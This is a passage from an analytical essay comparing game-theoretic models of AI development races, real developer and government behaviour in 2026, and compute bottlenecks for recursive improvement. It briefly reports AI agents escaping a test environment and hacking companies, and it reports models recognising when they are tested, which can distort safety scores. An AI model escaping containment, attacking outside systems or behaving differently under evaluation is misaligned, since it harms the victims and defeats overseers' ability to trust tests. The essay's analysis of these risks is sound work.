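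The essay also points out, correctly, that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but this makes a pause look easier than it is. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and that *q* is 20 per cent, well above the crossover. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Fear of losing can't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still lead both sides to race.

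Even the crossover depends on treating superintelligence as a zero-sum contest. In the RAND example, the loser still gets 20. If holding back in that example meant that nobody built AGI, a pact would be worth 0, mutual acceleration 60 − *c*, and breaking the pact 100 − *c*.

| What holding back means | Both prefer to race | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building AGI carefully** | Never | *c* below 16 | *c* above 16 |
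| **Not building AGI** | *c* below 60 | *c* from 60 to 100 | *c* above 100 |

The danger has to be about six times as great before the countries can keep a pact of the second kind without enforcement. An argument for a moratorium based on the RAND model depends on the bottom row, but the published result gives only the top row.

### If the rival will deploy anyway

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first posted in December 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In the model, two players are developing AGI, and each decides when to deploy it. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*.

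Leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. It cancels when a player compares leading with following, so a player prefers to lead once *V* is above

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

However, deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader only if *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*).

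Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the winner takes everything, *I* is 10, *π* is one half and *D* is 100, the region runs from 20 to 120. If *D* is 1,000 instead, it runs from 20 to 1,020. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the range in which deployment is a mistake but doesn't deter anyone from deploying.

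The right-hand column of the RAND table already contains this cancellation, so it is not a new reason for pessimism. The difference is in the alternative to racing. In the example, if *V* is 100, the leader expects −10 and the follower −50, so it is better to lead. But if both players could refrain and get 0, neither would gain by deploying first. For comparison, Tan models a nuclear standoff of this kind, in which a side that waits survives. With the same numbers, his formula for that case puts the threshold for a first strike at 120, and the threshold rises with *D*.

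Tan says his model differs from the RAND model because his race is already under way, with the opponent accelerating by default. This describes some races reasonably well, but it rules out by assumption that a pause could hold. He could defend it by arguing that mutual waiting could unravel. Players who are waiting may expect safety research or a growing prize to make deployment worthwhile eventually. Shortly before that day, each would rather deploy slightly too early than let the other go first, and the same reasoning applies the day before that. This argument is plausible if one side can deploy before the other notices, but much weaker if inspectors can see the preparations and the other side can respond.

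The cancellation also requires both players to be equally likely to build a safe AGI. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4, then leading also reduces its expected loss by a tenth of *D*. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 50, this halves the minimum prize for which it would deploy, from 20 to 10. With *D* at 100, it would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour premium. This is disturbing because fear of catastrophe now speeds up the race, and both players can believe that their own AGI is more likely to be safe.

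### If caution by one side reduces the danger

In the three models so far, a player can't make the world safer by holding back if its rival is determined to race. This is true in the RAND model because both countries lose *c* whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious country builds AGI first and makes it safer.

Suppose instead that the countries suffer the harm *c* only if an accelerating country wins. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins 30 per cent of the time, so holding back has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the harm. The country expects 44 − 0.7*c* if it holds back and 60 − *c* if it accelerates too, so it should hold back if *c* is above 53. States in Roussel and colleagues' model behave similarly when the harm is large, because a state that pauses may still win safely.

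| When the countries pay *c* | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Hold back whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If either accelerates** | *c* below 16 | *c* above 16 | Never |
| **If an accelerating country wins** | *c* below 23 | *c* from 23 to 53 | *c* above 53 |

The two versions differ in only one line of the model's payoffs, and neither is obviously more realistic. If the danger comes mainly from the first very powerful system, the bottom row seems closer to reality. But hurried development might also cause an international crisis or spread dangerous tools before anyone wins, and then the top row would be closer. Abraham and colleagues include misuse and instability between great powers among the risks in *c*, but in their model the countries incur *c* only when AGI arrives.

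### If rivals can watch and respond

Real competitors can change course during a race. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version of their game, in which AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability and the countries earn smaller returns until then. Each country can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently after any breach.

This makes the agreement much easier to sustain. Suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and that the smaller returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that breaks the agreement gains its advantage of 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If the rival reacts after one round, the breach is worth 1.6 and makes the danger certain, so the agreement can hold whenever *c* is above 1.6, instead of 16. The threshold rises to about 6.6 if the rival takes five rounds to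 react, and to about 10.4 if it takes ten.

Repeated play doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding repeated play makes competition worse, as do AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation emerge only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time. RAND has therefore published opposite findings about repeated play within a year, and a policymaker who read only one could easily assume it held generally.

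In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can vary their speed continuously between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between these two. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can support, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate *α* and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

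Consider two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the limit of what is safe. They discount future profits at 0.3 a year, and their profits grow at *α* − *β* = 0.2 a year if both race. Safety advances at 0.5, so profits grow at only 0.1 if both keep pace with it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) is a constant *h* whenever AI is ahead of safety. As multiples of current yearly profit, the two policies are worth

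racing: 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *h*),

pacing: 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

If *h* is 0.05, racing is worth 6.67, so both firms do better by racing. If *h* is 0.15, racing is worth 4, and both do better by pacing. Racing and pacing are worth the same when *h* is 0.1.

A hazard of 0.05 implies a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Racing is still more profitable because the firms count only their own lost profits and discount the future heavily. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

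What benefits both firms need not be an equilibrium, so the two equilibrium conditions have to be worked out separately. With a constant hazard, they are:

- Pacing can be an equilibrium if *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the speed of safety research.
- Racing in every situation is an equilibrium if *h* is at most (1 − *g*)*α*.

In the example, the cut-off for pacing is 0.1, the same value at which racing and pacing are equally profitable. The two values match because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing alone, so no agreement can give it less. The cut-off for racing depends only on *α*, so it can differ even when the net growth rate is the same. At a net growth rate of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.2 if *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2, but 0.4 if *α* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.6. Between the cut-offs for pacing and racing, both are equilibria, and the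 firms can get stuck in the worse one.

Above the higher cut-off, a firm that is ahead should slow down for a while even if its rival will always race. The leader determines how far AI has gone beyond what is safe, so slowing down adds some safe time until the rival catches up. The cancellation that Tan relies on therefore does not hold for a leader, but it does when the firms are exactly level, because if one races, the frontier moves forward whatever the other does.

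So far, each firm can see what the other is doing. Now suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. They neither earn profits nor create risk until then, so the rival learns about a breach late. By the time it starts racing in response, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because both are now moving at full speed. If *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

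| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria without a delay | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 6.67 | 5 | Racing only | Pacing never holds |
| **0.12** | 4.55 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 1.1 years |
| **0.15** | 4.00 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 3.1 years |
| **0.25** | 2.86 | 5 | Pacing only | Any delay |

The number of years depends on invented inputs. The more informative result is that secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate, because a firm then has something to gain from a head start. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. Tan is less optimistic about openness. He expects monitoring to calm a race early on but to provoke a rushed deployment near the end, when the weaker side sees that it is about to lose.

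Faster safety research also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If it advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cut-off for pacing falls from 0.1 to 0.04, so the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.05.

### Which conclusions hold and which reverse

| Conclusion | Abraham and colleagues | *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing is the best reply to a rival who will race regardless** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the prize is large enough | Not for a leader at a high hazard |
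| **Both sides can hold back in equilibrium** | Yes, if the danger is great enough | Yes, above the crossover risk | No | Yes, if the hazard is high enough |
| **A greater danger makes restraint easier** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Better prospects for the loser make restraint easier** | Yes | Yes, because less trust is needed | Yes | Not always |

The first conclusion comes closest to being robust, but it is close to a truism, because a danger is no reason to hold back if holding back can't reduce it. The conclusion can fail wherever one side's caution does reduce the danger.

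The second and third rows matter more for policy. After a serious accident that killed no more than a few thousand people, governments might decide that losing control would be much worse than they had thought. In three of the models, that could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable. Tan argues that such warning shots will not deter anyone. The number of models on each side should not settle the question, because Tan's players face a different choice. They compare being first with being second, while players in the other models can also compare racing with both holding back.

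The last row contains conflicting results. Tan recommends sharing the winner's gains, and raising *B* in the RAND model also makes cooperation easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, making competition less harmful can make cooperation harder. If *β* falls from 0.2 to 0.15 while *α* stays at 0.4, the cut-off for pacing rises from 0.1 to 0.125, because firms that do each other less damage earn more by racing together. A windfall agreement between companies could therefore weaken their reasons to slow down, unless it also reduced what each gained from its own progress.

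Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection has some force here. All four models have exactly two players, and each player acts as a single mind that knows the payoffs, so the models' matching conclusions can't show that these assumptions are harmless. Tan argues that the cancellation would survive with more players, since each would still suffer the same catastrophe, but an agreement to hold back might not, because each additional player could break it. Tan also thanks two of the three RAND authors for their feedback, which is ordinary good practice but means that the models are not independent in the way separate experiments might be.

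### What would settle the disagreement

In these models, an agreement is fragile if a side that breaks it can gain a decisive lead before the other side detects the breach and responds, which is something people could measure. In the repeated RAND game, this determines whether the threshold is 1.6 or 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it corresponds to the delay before hidden capabilities become public. Aschenbrenner and Ash worry about the same problem. More mathematics won't show whether a rival would hold back if it expected the same in return.

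Investigators would have to estimate how long a company or state could run a large secret AI project before outsiders noticed, and how long such a project would need to gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Inspections of data centres, tests of monitoring methods and records of the gap between companies' internal and public systems would help with the first estimate. The second depends on the speed of takeoff. If detection took three months and a decisive lead took three years, Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway would be hard to defend. If detection took three years and a decisive lead took three months, a pause would need much stronger safeguards than a promise to resume racing after a breach.

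Even a good answer would not settle whether a cautious side can reduce the danger while its rival races. That depends partly on a technical question, whether a safe AGI that arrived first could protect people from a reckless one built later. The essay assumes it could. If it couldn't, a careful winner would protect nobody unless the loser were careful too.

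## Do real AI developers and states match the players in race models?

The race models reach different conclusions about whether restraint can last, but they make similar assumptions about the players. Each model has two players, and each player acts as a single decision-maker. In most of the models, one player eventually wins a prize that settles the contest. Taking care slows a player down, and both players usually estimate the same risk of disaster. In some models, each player also knows exactly how capable the other is. The public actions of AI companies and governments in 2026 show how far they resemble these players.

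### Two players with one mind each

Race models leave out disagreement within companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The government also acts independently of the companies. In five weeks that summer, it twice restricted or delayed access to the most capable AI models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Several Chinese companies compete with each other as well as with American ones.

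This mismatch is mildly encouraging for American companies, because their government can change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. No higher authority can do that for the United States and China, so a two-player model without an enforcer fits the two countries better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither version can represent a bargain between companies and states. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose one in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as keeping access to profitable markets.

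Race models also let each player set its own speed, but Chinese developers' speed depends partly on what American developers do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The second figure is rough, based mainly on how far ahead American companies ought to be given that they have about 16 times as much computing power.

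Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and stops for six. If the follower's speed does not depend on the leader, the lead shrinks to one month. If half of that speed comes from following the leader, and the follower has nothing left to copy, the lead shrinks only to four months. A real follower would have a backlog of American models to learn from, so a short pause would probably reduce the lead by more than the second calculation implies. Even so, race models that treat developers' speeds as independent overstate how much of its lead a leader loses by slowing down.

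### A finish line and a decisive prize

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that there is anything lasting to win. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but states can keep adding military AI capabilities indefinitely. A state could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or disable its rival, and Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want that should admit it.

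Arbel and Tokson also argue that a lead is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they argue that those leads depend on factories and unwritten skills, while AI methods spread through papers, software and staff who change employers.

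This counts heavily against winner-takes-all models, but firms can race without a finish line. There is no finish line in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms earn more when they are more capable, and that is enough to make them race when the hazard is low.

Arbel and Tokson allow one possible exception. An AI able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a lasting one, though they think this would take exponential growth and expect diminishing returns instead. The requirement is actually slightly stricter, because steady exponential growth keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shortens. If two developers follow the same path seven months apart and software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software stays just over twice as efficient as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same seven-month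 lead makes it 128 times as efficient.

The exception has become harder to dismiss since they wrote in May 2026. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

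Even an enormous lead in AI might not be decisive between nuclear powers. James Fearon argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never rehearse the attack, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also question whether winning would let a state dominate the losers completely. If these arguments are right, the winner of a race between the United States and China would gain much less than the maximum advantage, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

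But states act on what they think the prize is. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, notes that fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack its rival's AI project first, even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. Most race models leave out such preemptive attacks. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race creates one, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other. That is a good reason for politicians to stop talking about a race, but it also undercuts the title of Arbel and Tokson's article, because a race that began with a mistake is still a race for those in it.

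### Capability as one number that rivals can see

In Armstrong and colleagues' public setting, the leader knows its advantage and chooses its safety level based on it. American officials have measurements of their lead over China but don't seem to trust them. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up. Underestimating the lead could matter a good deal. If a leader with an enmity of 0.8 leads by 0.4 but believes it leads by only 0.2, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives it a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

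Sarah Kreps regards this kind of uncertainty as the main danger. She argues that a long period in which states cannot judge each other's progress makes miscalculation more likely, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Armstrong and colleagues' mixed results about revealing capabilities neither support nor refute her argument, because their model does not include war, the outcome she fears.

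At the end of November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI capability. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts each token (a word or part of one) in a text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, on text that it has kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that OpenAI calls transformative appeared below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no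 first limit or date.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that the measure does not depend on the second stage of training. In that stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results and so teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply:

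| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects developers to game any such limit, as Goodhart's law implies. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. They could also use the time to find better training methods, a problem that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes from Anthropic's reply.

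Kaplan works for a competitor, but Pachocki had already conceded much of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he named, including that developers use different data and so cannot compare their figures directly, and that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Developers can use perplexity as a warning that a new base model may have surprising abilities, but a limit on it alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies.

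The table raises a more basic problem for race models. If one developer had built GPT-4.5 and another o3, which one was ahead would depend on the measure. A single number for the size of a lead can therefore hide the fact that another measure would put the other developer ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

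Disclosure can also change the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how capable a rival is doesn't make a team more capable, but OpenAI's rivals learned from o1's release which approach to copy. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report for this reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what was driving the acceleration might give others a roadmap for going faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A scheme for monitoring rivals therefore has to show their progress without revealing their methods.

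### What safety costs

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up one unit of capability for each unit of safety. Nobody knows the real ratio, but developers do report giving up some capability work for safety. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

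More safety research seems to require little extra computing power. Anthropic calculated that safety work took 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Doubling that share would leave 88 per cent for everything else instead of 94. If progress were proportional to the remainder, a year's progress would take less than 13 months. By contrast, a developer that postpones training until it can secure or understand the next model may lose nearly all of the time it waits. The harsh trade-off in race models therefore describes delaying training better than it describes devoting computing power to safety research.

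Safety may sometimes help a company compete. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. Anthropic's larger recent models also scored better than its smaller ones on an automated test of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intend. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan warns, however, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If the larger models behaved well because they noticed the test, their scores are not evidence that greater capability brings greater safety.

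### Disagreement about the danger

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and describes an argument inside OpenAI over how fast it can safely go. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Researchers disagree even about whether a faster race raises or lowers risk. In one collection, Kreps says a fast race could make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that haste is already leading companies to cut corners.

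A single government that thinks the risk of doom is low can be enough to prevent an agreement to pause. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, players have no incentive to break a pause when the risk of doom is above 10 per cent, provided that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 30. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would have kept to a pause, but once it understands that the first will race, its best reply is to race too. Both therefore race even though the average of their estimates, 17.5 per cent, is well above the threshold.

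Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason to deploy that comes from trusting one's own AI more than a rival's, also has a real counterpart. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems to worry at least as much about what such states would do with AI as about accidents, but the effect on a race is similar, because each side has a further reason to be first and more fear would not necessarily slow either of them down.

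### The best case that the race is real

This leaves room for the weaker claim that developers and governments go faster because of each other. American officials say so openly. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Vice President Vance warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese AI. Senior Democrats have used similar language. Companies keep their methods secret and release models in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and two more leading models in November.

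Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down, but AI that speeds up research would do so even for a company with no rivals. Officials and lobbyists also have a motive to talk about a race with China, because it is a convenient argument against regulation. What the companies say about their own caution is harder to dismiss. If OpenAI considers a safety pause a competitive disadvantage, it must think that someone else will gain from it. It is hard to deny that there is a race in this sense, but whether the winner would get a decisive prize depends on how takeoff goes.

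### The moves of autumn 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, and Altman wrote that he agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

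These statements look like moves in a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too. OpenAI's leaders complain of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the doubt that makes a hunter settle for hare. In the RAND example, however, a rival's holding back is worth 16 to a country that is accelerating and 16 plus *c* to one that is holding back, where *c* is the cost of the danger. Each country therefore wants the other to slow down, whatever it intends to do itself. Tan's players would also call for restraint if doing so did them no harm.

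An action that sets a developer back is better evidence. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that the American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay is between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A developer in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has no reason to give up that time alone, but in several other models it can have one. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take more care when it is well ahead, the frontrunner pauses alone in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion, and a leading firm slows down when the hazard is high in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

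Outsiders can't be sure that Anthropic sacrificed anything by delaying training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. The blog also found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the listing makes the delay more believable, but it doesn't reveal the motive. The delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which a company that cared only about winning would also want. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but the blog points out that an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't settle what the delay cost.

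### Games with human players

Role-playing exercises use human players instead of the equations in race models. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies, and facilitators tell them the consequences of their decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on 43 of these games. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. International agreements and threats to their survival were recurring themes, and weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

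Such a game is a surrogate system in Mäki's sense, since people study it to learn about real rivalries. One clear advantage over the formal models is that participants bring their own fears and disagreements, so nobody has to invent a shared estimate of risk for them. However, the designers still decide how AI advances and how dangerous it is, and players who gamble and lose suffer no real harm. The findings also rest on facilitators' experience rather than controlled comparisons. They are good evidence of how an agreement could form or break down, including ways that a modeller might not have thought of, but not of how likely a government's actual rival is to keep one.

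### Observations that would tell the models apart

The models differ most in how a developer should respond to a rival's actions, so the most useful evidence would come from watching what a developer does after a rival has visibly sped up or slowed down.

| What observers might see | Which model it would support |
|---|---|
| **A developer keeps racing after its rivals have verifiably slowed down** | A one-off prisoner's dilemma |
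| **It slows down once its rivals have, and speeds up again if they do** | A stag hunt or a repeated game |
| **It slows down only while it is well ahead** | Armstrong and colleagues' |
| **It slows down while a close rival visibly races** | One in which a single side's caution reduces the danger |
| **A weaker developer rushes to deploy once inspectors reveal that it is losing** | Tan's |

One slowdown would prove little, since a developer can slow down because of a technical problem or a shortage of chips. Observers would need records of when training runs began and how much computing power went into improving capabilities, but developers can relabel that work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to make such relabelling harder. They would rather count some harmless work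 as capabilities research than let companies disguise capabilities research as other work, and they want a rule that experts could apply without much argument.

An independent party would also have to see the records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the promise has not entirely survived, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect.

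The first test could come soon, because Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If it extended the delay while a close competitor was openly training a larger model, a one-off prisoner's dilemma would describe its choices poorly. If it started on time, observers would learn very little, because it might have finished the work.

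## Can the software feedback loop be studied with everything else held fixed?

Eth and Davidson's equation contains a fixed stock of hardware and one kind of research effort, which AI supplies. In practice, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI companies keep buying more chips. Mäki would let a modeller leave both out as long as the loop works the same way without them. Whether it does depends largely on how well research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

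### When researchers run short of computing power

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about 20 per cent more computing power per researcher when the elasticity is 2, and about 5 per cent more when it is 0.5. Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

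AI that can do research is like a flood of new researchers. Let *K* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. Two standard formulas are

elasticity 0.5: research output = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*)

elasticity 2: research output = ((√*K* + √*L*)/2)².

If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows, research output rises as follows:

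| Research labour | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| **100** | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| **Unlimited** | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling that extra labour cannot raise, though the ceiling can be high. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 10 instead of 2 if computing power had a tenth of the total weight, so research could speed up almost tenfold before extra labour stopped helping. But it could not keep speeding up, because discoveries would keep getting harder while research output stayed flat.

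Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the condition for an explosion when hardware is fixed. In terms of *r*, the returns to research, their results are:

- With an elasticity above 1, *r* has to be above 1, as in Eth and Davidson's equation.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to be above 1. If labour accounts for a third of spending, *r* has to be above 3.
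- With an elasticity below 1, no value of *r* is enough as long as discoveries get harder to find.

The last condition has an exception, but only if progress feeds on itself so strongly that a constant number of human researchers could also have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. Treating research as a single input therefore amounts to assuming that the elasticity is above 1.

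### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Following the logic of the wage example, they checked how much more computing power per employee the companies used as computing power became cheaper relative to staff.

Computing power became much cheaper, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. They then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models of the day. Such experiments have become more expensive, because the largest models have grown faster than the price of computing power has fallen. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity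 cannot be negative, so the sensible reading is a value near zero, which would rule out an explosion unless the exception applies.

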